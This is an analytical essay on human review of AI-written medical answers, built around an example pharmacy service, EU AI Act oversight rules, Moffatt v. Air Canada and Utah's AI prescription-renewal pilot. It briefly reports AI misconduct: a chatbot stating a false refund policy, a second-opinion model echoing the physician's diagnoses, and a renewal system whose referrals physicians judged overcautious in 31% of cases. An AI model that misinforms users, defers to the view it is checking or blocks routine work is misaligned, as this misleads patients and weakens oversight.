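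Huang and colleagues observe that checking becomes much harder even slightly outside one's specialty. A hospital pharmacist who specialises in cancer drugs may be no better than a careful colleague at checking an answer about epilepsy medicines in pregnancy. Routing answers by subject could therefore lower the miss rate, but it splits the queue, and each small group of specialists needs its own spare capacity. Huang and colleagues also chose doctoral students over professors because, in the pilot, senior researchers with broad knowledge were often less attentive to fine details.

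### Judging before seeing the draft

If reading a draft biases the pharmacist, she could write her own answer first. Everett and colleagues tested both orders with 70 American physicians. One group saw a GPT-4 system's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group gave their own first and could revise them after seeing the system's. In both groups, the system compared the two opinions and commented on each.

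Judging before seeing the system's view brought no measurable benefit. The group that judged first scored 75% before seeing the system's view and 82% after, while the group that saw it first scored 85%. This difference could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, the group that saw the system's view first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

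The system scored 87% to 90% on its own, though, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. People who rely on advice do well when it is mostly right. The trial doesn't test whether forming an opinion first protects physicians against bad advice, which is the reason for forming one first. Even with this system, physicians' scores on final diagnoses and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw its view.

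The trial also showed that a model's second opinion can be influenced by the first. When the physicians went first, their diagnoses were included in the system's input. In a sample of these cases, the system's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the system went first. A model that has read the pharmacist's answer is likely to agree with it. A service that runs a second check on her edited version should give the checker only the claims and the sources, without mentioning that a pharmacist wrote the claims.

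I would still have the pharmacist answer first for a small class of dangerous questions, such as those about blood thinners. This takes a few extra minutes, but it gives her a chance to notice what the draft leaves out.

### Evidence claim by claim

Showing the relevant passage beside each claim saves the pharmacist from searching for it. *DeepFact* suggests that evidence helps experts, but the form of the evidence matters. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite one study in which a model's explanations helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing falsehoods. They also cite a study in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

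Zhang and colleagues work out mathematically when several small checks are safer than one large one. They borrow the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful prover that she doesn't trust. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

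1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which a bungled check always passes. If a claim must pass n such checks, a false claim gets through with probability at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ, and a true one with probability at least (ac)ⁿ, where a is the lowest chance that the model supplies what the check needs. Adding checks lowers both bounds, so it keeps out more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

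In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person checks the product of two large tables of numbers. Multiplying the tables again would expose any error, but she is assumed to do this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so she could accept a wrong product in up to 6.2% of cases. A quick randomised test is much easier to do but exposes a wrong product only half the time. Five of these tests together accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. Only the five tests together meet a 5% limit on false acceptance. This result depends on the person's assumed reliability, and when Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed difficulty of the full calculation, it meets the limit too.

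By the same reasoning, a 2% spoiling rate is hard to achieve. Suppose the pharmacist checks an answer's eight correct claims one by one, and any slip leads her to change the answer for the worse. To spoil no more than 2% of correct answers, she can slip on only about one claim in 400. If she slips on one in 100, she spoils nearly 8%. It is therefore best to display claims one by one only if they are flagged or concern doses, interactions or warnings. She also needs to read the whole answer, in case a warning is missing.

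### Marking uncertainty at a finer grain

A service could instead colour the parts of a draft that the model was unsure about. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people without medical jobs answer eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. Participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning, or for each word, or they saw no score.

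None of the markings improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. Marking single words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and people agreed more with both its right and wrong answers. Scores for each step led people to open source links on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and to search the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Some participants seem to have relied on the scores instead of looking things up.

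Villavicencio and colleagues used confidence scores from GPT-4o-mini without selecting them for quality, so better scores might give better results. Professionals might also use the scores differently. On this evidence, though, a pharmacist's screen should show the passage that contradicts a claim, or state that the search found none, and leave out the model's confidence.

### A second reader

Two pharmacists who make different mistakes will catch more errors than one, but the second can also introduce errors. In the example service, 30 of the 125 flagged answers are wrong. At the assumed rates, the first pharmacist misses 4.5 of these errors and introduces 1.9, leaving 6.4 wrong answers. If a second pharmacist with the same rates rereads all 125 and her mistakes are independent, about 3.3 are wrong after her review. The second review prevents about three wrong answers a day for $1,250, so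 it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than about $410.

Having the second pharmacist read only the answers that the first one changed, about 27 a day, is cheaper. She removes most of the errors the first one introduced, for a net gain of 1.1 correct answers at a cost of $274. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than about $250, so it is not quite worthwhile at the assumed $200 but clearly is for dangerous drugs. The gain will be smaller if both pharmacists trained at the same hospital and share its habits.

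An AI system can also be the second reader. Huang and colleagues tried a rule that changed a verdict only if both the expert and an AI agent agreed. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in one round and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the next. With 143 test claims, these are differences of one to three claims, too few to show whether the rule helps or hurts.

### Errors left after review

The table shows how many wrong answers still reach users each day in the example service, for four assumed kinds of reviewer. When the pharmacist sees only flagged answers, each figure includes the 20 errors that the source check missed.

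| Errors missed | Correct answers spoiled | Review the 125 flagged | Review all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| 15% | 0.5% | 25.0 | 12.3 |
| 40% | 2% | 33.9 | 39.0 |
| 40% | 0.5% | 32.5 | 24.8 |

If the expert's spoiling rate is 2%, reviewing every answer instead of only the flagged ones makes no difference in the first case and leaves more wrong answers in the third. At 0.5%, it removes another 12.7 wrong answers a day in the second case and 7.7 in the fourth. The spoiling rate has little effect when she reviews only flagged answers, because only 95 of those are correct, but it determines whether reviewing everything helps, because she then reviews all 950 correct answers.

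Real reviewers are unlikely to have the same rates in both columns. Among flagged answers, 24% are wrong, while someone who reads everything finds an error in only one answer out of twenty and may stop expecting any. The studies above offer little guidance on how experts perform when nearly everything they read is correct. About 40% of the claims in *DeepFact* were unsupported, and the physicians who got altered advice in the Pakistani trial had errors in three of their six cases. Evidence on spoiling is also scarce. The most direct evidence comes from g-AMIE, where physicians' edits made the diagnoses worse more often than better, which doesn't support a rate as low as 0.5%.

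Even if a service achieved 0.5%, it would have to pay for 875 more reviews a day. In the second case, these would cost $8,750, or about $690 for each wrong answer prevented, which is more than three times the assumed cost of a wrong answer.

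## Who is responsible for a checked answer

Under the earlier assumptions, about 26 wrong answers a day still reach users of the example service after the source check and the pharmacist's review. When a wrong answer harms someone, the cause may lie with the company that runs the service, whoever maintains the collection of leaflets, whoever set the referral rule, or the pharmacist. Each controls something the others don't, so each needs a separate duty.

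### Four duties

The company is responsible for the system as a whole. It chose the model, decided to offer it for questions about medicines, and is the only party the user deals with. Someone must also be responsible for choosing the sources in the collection and removing each leaflet when a new one replaces it. Whoever sets the referral threshold decides which answers reach users without a pharmacist's review, and so accepts some harm in exchange for lower costs and shorter waits. The pharmacist is responsible for her decisions on the cases she receives, given the information and time she had.

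A notice that "a pharmacist supervises this service" would make the pharmacist seem responsible for all 26 of the day's wrong answers, although about three quarters of them were never referred to her. Another reason to make someone responsible for the referral rule is that a manager judged only on the pharmacists' pay could save $2,000 a day by referring nothing, and 24 more wrong answers would then reach users each day.

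### What EU law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly covers the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A pharmacy chain that bought the assistant would be a deployer, and one that built its own might be both provider and deployer.

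The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds these measures in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

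- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- stop the system safely

The pharmacist would therefore need to know that some "supported" verdicts are wrong, see the passage behind each one, and have the power to change a draft or stop the assistant. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors, no time per case and no maximum workload. Its only numerical requirement is that two people separately confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

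Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, left this sentence unchanged, as the copy in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. In the Act's original wording, deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. They must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Retrieved leaflets arguably count as input data, so this is the closest either article comes to a duty concerning the sources. On the referral threshold, the articles offer only the general principle that oversight should match the risk.

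The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before they would have taken effect. According to the European Commission, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The example service might fall outside both annexes if it only repeated leaflets. But software that advises a particular patient may count as a medical device, so the company would need legal advice before launch.

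Enforcement will be difficult too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to requirements such as effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but will find it harder to confirm that a pharmacist remains aware of her own automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. Even a well-trained pharmacist may over-rely on the system if she has a long queue and sees a reassuring green label on every claim.

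### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The AI Act's oversight rules don't determine who pays when a user acts on a wrong answer. One Canadian tribunal has applied ordinary negligence law to that question.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website, which stated that the policy did not cover claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

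In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, over information its chatbot gave a customer. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

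The link to the correct page did not protect the airline, so a citation, or a note telling users to read the leaflet, may not protect a company either. Checking the chatbot's claim against that page could have shown it was false before Moffatt read it. The tribunal required reasonable care, not perfection, which should help a company that can prove it ran a sensible check. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision doesn't specify how much checking would have been enough.

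The airline's tariff defence also failed for lack of evidence, since it relied on the tariff's terms without supplying them. It supplied no evidence of the bereavement fare either. Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline's case, and he accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes it as an incremental development of the law. The case also concerned only a few hundred dollars. A claim for an injury after a wrong dose would raise questions about medical causation and professional negligence that Rivers had no reason to consider.

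### Therapy in Colorado

Some American states reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) does this for psychotherapy. The governor signed it on 3 June 2026, and the legislature's summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), gives the law's effective date as 12 August. Therapists may not let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client unless the therapist, client and system interact in real time. They also may not let it produce treatment plans or recommendations without reviewing and approving them.

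The act requires the therapist to participate actively, and reviewing a conversation afterwards doesn't count. If CataractBot offered therapy, its doctors' later verdicts would not be enough. The silent physicians who watched AMIE's chats in Boston probably wouldn't meet the requirement either. Signing the advice before release, as in the g-AMIE study, would satisfy the rule on treatment plans, but not the rule on conversations if the interview counted as therapy. Colorado therefore requires supervision of therapeutic conversations to be at least as demanding as live watching, the most expensive option in the example service.

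The act also forbids anyone to imply that a licensed psychotherapist provides or endorses an AI system's output. A medicines service could sensibly adopt a similar rule for pharmacists. It could then label the 125 answers that a pharmacist reviews each day as pharmacist-checked, but not the other 875.

Colorado's provisions on advertising state that they don't make therapists liable for defects attributable to an AI system's developer or deployer, whose liability falls under consumer protection law. Therapists may still be liable under other rules for a careless review. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, as enacted in 2025, is stricter. It bars AI from therapeutic communication, and professionals who use AI for support tasks such as writing notes keep "full responsibility" for its outputs. Colorado makes therapists responsible for reviewing outputs, which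 is easier to justify if they can't control how the system works. Digital Health Insights reports that Vermont passed a law on AI and mental health services in June 2026.

### When the reviewer only takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. The system and its makers keep their reputation. Ben Green, who studied policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that people often can't do what such policies expect of them. The policies can then make a faulty system look acceptable because somebody is nominally watching it. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* makes a similar complaint about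 people who treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human is involved. (IAPP is an association of privacy professionals.)

The example service could easily put its pharmacists in this position. If false alarms raised the number of referrals to 425 a day and the company kept two pharmacists on duty, each referral would get under three minutes, or about 21 seconds per claim. Their screen might also show only the draft and the verdicts, and the software might release any answer they hadn't opened within ten minutes. Their names would then be on the answers, but they would have too little time and information to find most errors, and no power to stop an answer they hadn't reached.

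Defenders of human review can reply that these faults are specific to one arrangement and that a company can correct them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart proves nothing. It recommends a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalation, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. In the example service, a referred answer could stay hidden until a pharmacist acts, and a user who has waited too long could get the number of a local pharmacy instead of the draft. A pharmacist who finds a faulty leaflet could suspend all answers about that medicine without asking a manager. The company could also guarantee pharmacists six minutes per case. Two pharmacists could then handle at most 200 referrals in a ten-hour day, and the company would have to bring in a third or turn away any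 further questions.

The company should also track how often pharmacists change a draft. On the earlier assumptions, they would change about 27 of the 125 flagged answers. If the number fell to three, the pharmacists might be approving drafts without reading them, but the drafts might also have improved, or the check might be flagging more correct drafts.

The IAPP article is professional advice, not a study, and the experiments on experts described earlier did not compare reviewers who had these powers with reviewers who lacked them. Their results only partly support the reply. Personal stakes did not make people reliable, since the *DeepFact* experts and some of Recchia and colleagues' freelancers made many mistakes even though their pay depended on accuracy. The edits by g-AMIE's physicians showed that authority didn't guarantee better answers either. There is stronger evidence for better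 information, because the *DeepFact* experts improved after seeing a search agent's evidence, though perhaps partly because they looked twice.

A reviewer needs the power to stop an answer, because without it she can't prevent harm even when she is right. But naming a reviewer and giving her a veto doesn't show that her review improves the answers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that there is no evidence that human oversight works at all. That claim is too broad, but it is a fair challenge to a company that has never measured how well its own reviewers perform.

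### What the record must hold

If the company keeps only the final answer and the name of the pharmacist who approved it, any investigation will lead to that pharmacist. To trace an error to its cause, the company needs a record of every step.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the writing model and the checker, with their instructions | Whether the same fault appears when the step runs again |
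| The question, the draft, each rewritten claim and each dropped sentence | Whether splitting or rewriting lost a condition |
| Search queries, and passages as retrieved with their version dates | Whether the source was wrong or outdated, or the search missed a better one |
| The verdict on each claim | Whether the checker misread a good passage |
| The risk score, the threshold and the reason for referral or release | Whether the rule or the estimate behind it failed |
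| The expert's identity and what her screen showed | Whether she had the right training and information |
| Her edits and the text that the user received | Whether she missed an error or introduced one |
| The time of each step and the length of the queue | How long she had, and whether the user acted before a correction |

The company must store the text of each passage, because a link to a leaflet will later open the newest version. Storage costs little. If the service retrieves ten two-kilobyte passages for each of its 8,000 daily claims, the text takes up 160 megabytes a day, or less than 60 gigabytes a year.

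Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for a dispute. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, and the tribunal decided the case 15 months later. The article also covers only automatic logs that the deployer controls, so a company might comply without keeping the pharmacist's edits.

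### A wrong dose that passes both checks

This case is invented, and the leaflet wording is again simplified, so nobody should use it to choose a dose. A man who already takes a diuretic, a medicine that makes the body pass more water, has a new prescription for lisinopril. On 20 April he tells the assistant about both medicines. He has 10 mg tablets and can't remember whether to start with a half or a whole one. His doctor had told him to take a half.

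The January leaflet gives a starting dose of 10 mg for adults. On 3 March the manufacturer added that patients who take a diuretic should start with 5 mg, but nobody updated the service's collection.

1. At 9:02 the model drafts "Start with one whole tablet (10 mg) once a day."
2. The program rewrites this as "The starting dose of lisinopril for adults with high blood pressure is 10 mg once a day." The rewritten claim no longer mentions the diuretic.
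3. The source check finds the January leaflet and marks the claim as supported.
4. The service refers every dose question from users who take another medicine, so the answer goes to a pharmacist.
5. She opens it at 9:31, with nine other cases waiting. Her screen shows the draft, the verdict and the passage, but not the diuretic or the leaflet's date. She approves the answer after 40 seconds.
6. The man takes a whole tablet, faints when he stands up and breaks his wrist.

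An investigator with the full record can test whether the outdated leaflet, the most obvious candidate, was the cause. They can run the check again, changing one thing at a time and repeating each run in case the checker's verdicts vary.

| | Claim as rewritten | Claim with the diuretic restored |
|---|---|---|
| January leaflet | Supported | Supported |
| March leaflet | Supported | Refuted |

The source check catches the error only if the company both updates the leaflet and restores the diuretic to the rewritten claim. With the new leaflet alone, the claim would still pass, because it is true of adults in general. Restoring only the diuretic would also fail, because the January leaflet has no separate dose for people who take one. An investigator who stopped at the leaflet would have left the rewriting fault in place for the next user.

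The person in charge of the sources left an outdated leaflet in use for 48 days. The company is responsible for the program that dropped the diuretic, the screen that didn't show it, and a queue that encouraged rushing. The referral rule worked. The pharmacist approved a dose without opening the conversation, where she would have seen the diuretic mentioned, and a professional body might criticise her for that. The record can't establish whether she was negligent, but it gives those who must decide more evidence than her name alone. If a court followed the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the company could not avoid liability to the man by blaming the software.

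The record also helps the company find other people at risk. If two answers a day relied on the old passage after 3 March, 96 users received such an answer, and the company can contact those who mentioned a diuretic. If the service counts as high-risk and the injury as a serious incident, the company will have to report the incident once Article 26 applies.

### What leaves the service with each question

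Checking an answer can reveal a user's medical circumstances to people she never contacted. With one web search per claim, the example service would send 8,000 queries a day to a search company, and with SAFE's five queries per claim it could send 40,000. Rewriting claims so that they make sense alone exposes more, because it adds the user's circumstances. "A 34-year-old pregnant woman who takes lithium can take ibuprofen" is a good claim to check, but it reveals a great deal about her to the search company. Even if each query contains only one detail, several queries sent within a few seconds may be easy to link.

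A service that searches its own copy of the leaflets sends no queries outside. When it needs the web, it can search in general terms, such as "lithium ibuprofen interaction pregnancy", and then, on its own computers, compare the passages it finds with the user's age and circumstances. It should send the query from its own server so that the search company doesn't receive the user's network address. If another company hosts the checking model, that company receives the full claim, so the contract should limit how long the company may keep the text and how it may use it.

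The pharmacist needs more detail than a search engine does, as the diuretic example shows, so the service should remove what identifies the user and keep what affects the answer. A case number can replace the name, and an age can replace the date of birth. If an outside company supplies the experts, the service should find out who can open a case and whether they can keep a copy. Having three experts vote, instead of asking one, triples the number of experts who read the case.

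Users also need an honest description of how their data is protected. Colorado's act forbids anyone to suggest that an AI system protects user data in a way comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. It also requires AI use in therapy to comply with privacy law, including HIPAA, the federal law on health information. In the EU, when data protection law requires deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a data protection impact assessment, they will have to use the provider's information about the system in it.

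The audit record is a large collection of health information, and the company has reasons both to keep and to delete it. The company can store names and contact details separately, linked to each case only by a number, and log everyone who looks them up. Once it no longer expects to send corrections or face legal action, it can delete the names and keep the claims, passages and verdicts for studying errors. It must still search the remaining text for identifying details, because users may mention their names, doctors or home towns in their questions.

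## Testing the system and deciding how much review to keep

The estimate of about 26 wrong answers a day in the example service combines assumed rates for the source check and the pharmacist. A real service could measure each rate correctly and still get the total wrong, because the flagged errors may be the ones pharmacists find hardest, or corrections may arrive after users have left. Only tests of the whole chain, from question to final reply, can measure how many materially wrong answers users receive.

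### Hidden runs, planted errors and second readers

Before launch, the assistant can work on real questions without users seeing its answers. Pharmacists reply to users as before, while the assistant drafts, checks and refers answers in the background. Other pharmacists then mark every draft without knowing which ones the check flagged. A run of 1,000 answers would contain about 50 wrong ones, enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. A hidden run can't show how users would respond to the answers, such as whether they would ask a follow-up question or act on only half of the advice.

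Staff can test the system by planting errors in it. They copy an old question, change a dose or delete a warning in its correct answer, and send the answer through the system as if the model had just written it. No user is waiting for the reply, so a missed error harms nobody. Staff can plant the error before the source check to test every step, or in the pharmacist's queue to test only her review. Planting five a day in her queue would give 150 cases in a month and cost $50 a day in reviewing time. If she missed 15% of them, the service would know her miss rate to within about 6 percentage points. She should know that these tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

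Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Huang and colleagues' source check did far better on false claims that experts had written than on errors in real chatbot answers. The most useful errors to plant are therefore copies of ones the service has already missed.

In a blind second review, another pharmacist judges the same answers without knowing what the first one decided. Suppose the first finds 40 errors in a batch, the second finds 36, and 32 of these are the same. The second has found 80% of the errors that the first found. If she also found 80% of all the errors, the batch contains 36/0.8 = 45. Together they found 44, so they missed one. If both tend to miss the same kinds of error, the batch contains more than 45.

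The service also has to audit a random sample of the answers that the check did not flag. In the example service, 20 of these 875 daily answers are wrong, and no pharmacist sees them. Without audits, a check that had stopped working would produce fewer flags and fewer corrections, which could look like an improvement in the answers.

### What a sample can establish

Suppose reviewers check n cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p that makes the probability 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

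| Cases reviewed, none with a serious error | Highest compatible error rate | Errors this would mean in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

These limits assume that the reviewed cases resemble future ones and that reviewers notice every serious error. If reviewers miss 40% of serious errors, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a rate as high as 2.0%, instead of 1.2%. The limit is also higher for a small group within the sample. If 10 of the 250 cases concerned blood thinners, finding no errors in those 10 would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26% for that group.

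When auditors do find errors, the margin of error on the measured rate is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If auditors checked 100 unflagged answers a day for 30 days and the true error rate was 2.3%, they would find about 69 errors in 3,000 answers. The margin would be 0.54 points, putting the rate between about 1.8% and 2.8%, or 15 to 25 missed errors a day. Since the check catches 30 errors a day, its catch rate would be between 55% and 66%. The example service's two pharmacists have time for only 75 extra reviews a day, so this audit would take them 40 days.

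The result is precise enough for some decisions. If a wrong answer costs $200, referral is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds 8%, which is above the measured range, so the service can keep releasing unflagged answers. For dangerous drugs, where a wrong answer costs $10,000, the threshold is 2.4%, which is within the measured range. These drugs therefore need their own audit, with enough cases to show whether their error rate is above 2.4%.

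Auditors' mistakes can distort the result more than chance does. If they miss 15% of the errors and wrongly mark 2% of correct answers as errors, they will report an error rate of 3.9% when the true rate is 2.3%, and half of the errors they report will be false. A larger sample would reduce the random error but not this bias. A second pharmacist should confirm each reported error before it counts, and planted errors can show how many the auditors miss.

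### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a gradual reduction of review in a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The terms of the pilot are in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title.

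A patient proves her identity and photographs her old prescription label or pill bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network with dispensing records, and then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Cases that are complex or fall outside the guidelines go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

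| Phase | Cases | Physician review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of referred cases |

Press accounts differ from these terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relies on Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, which would mean at least 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs, many drugs may enter phase two after a physician has reviewed one or two renewals, or none. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample,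 but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no score that the system must reach before the next phase. Utah's later pilot with Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, does set a threshold. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system needs physicians' agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A system that physicians would dispute 3% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing by luck, and one they would dispute 1% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing. Even with these possible errors, a fixed threshold makes it harder for the company or the state to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good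 enough.

Phase three has its own weakness, because a sample's reliability depends on how many cases are reviewed, not on their share of the total. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and ten contained a serious error, a 10% sample would miss all ten in 35% of months, and a 5% sample would miss them all in 60%.

### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and called 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

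| | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| System referred the case | 280 | 193 | 87 |

If the reviewing physician was always right, 258 of these requests needed a closer look. The system referred 193 of them and missed 65. Its catch rate was therefore 75%, and its false-alarm rate was about 12%.

The state also gives a more favourable figure. A second physician reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Counting only the remaining 3% as errors would raise the catch rate to about 90%. But this second review could only improve the system's score, because no second physician checked the 91% that the first had approved. A blind second review of a random sample from both groups would have been a fairer test.

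Agreement also doesn't prove that the system was correct. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it never asked about. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the state has since started an independent review. The review partly answers *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum that criticised the pilot for having no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing its findings.

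About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. In its analyses, Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to ordinary users. Physicians were approving every prescription during this time, so the absence of incidents can't show what would happen without their review.

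### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), who had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without these checks, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

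The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that Doctronic must show consistent safety before phase two, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. They also invited the board to review the data.

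This is a good answer for phase one, but the board's objection applies mostly to the later phases, when the system will issue renewals before any physician has seen them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded in a memorandum of 6 May that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but may not show new kidney disease or recent test results, and that such information matters most in long-term treatment. It still advised against making access to full medical records compulsory, partly because many patients have no regular doctor. Doctronic would instead recommend retrieving the records or booking a free video appointment, and would record why a patient declined.

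The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs:

- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, would leave the list.
- Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, would answer questions about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. They would also see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that.
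- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These proposals weaken the memorandum's case against compulsory records. The memorandum argued that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it asked for laboratory results for several drugs still on the list.

The state has kept the pilot but removed two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The 12-month agreement ends in late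 October 2026 and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

### When to bring review back

A service should decide before a trial which results would let it reduce review and which would make it bring review back. It should make these decisions separately for each class of question, because a good record on skin creams doesn't justify less review for blood thinners. HealthDay describes a newer Utah pilot, run by Nolla Health, that covers only eight acne treatments applied to the skin. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before release and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% a month. These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, which is reasonable because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

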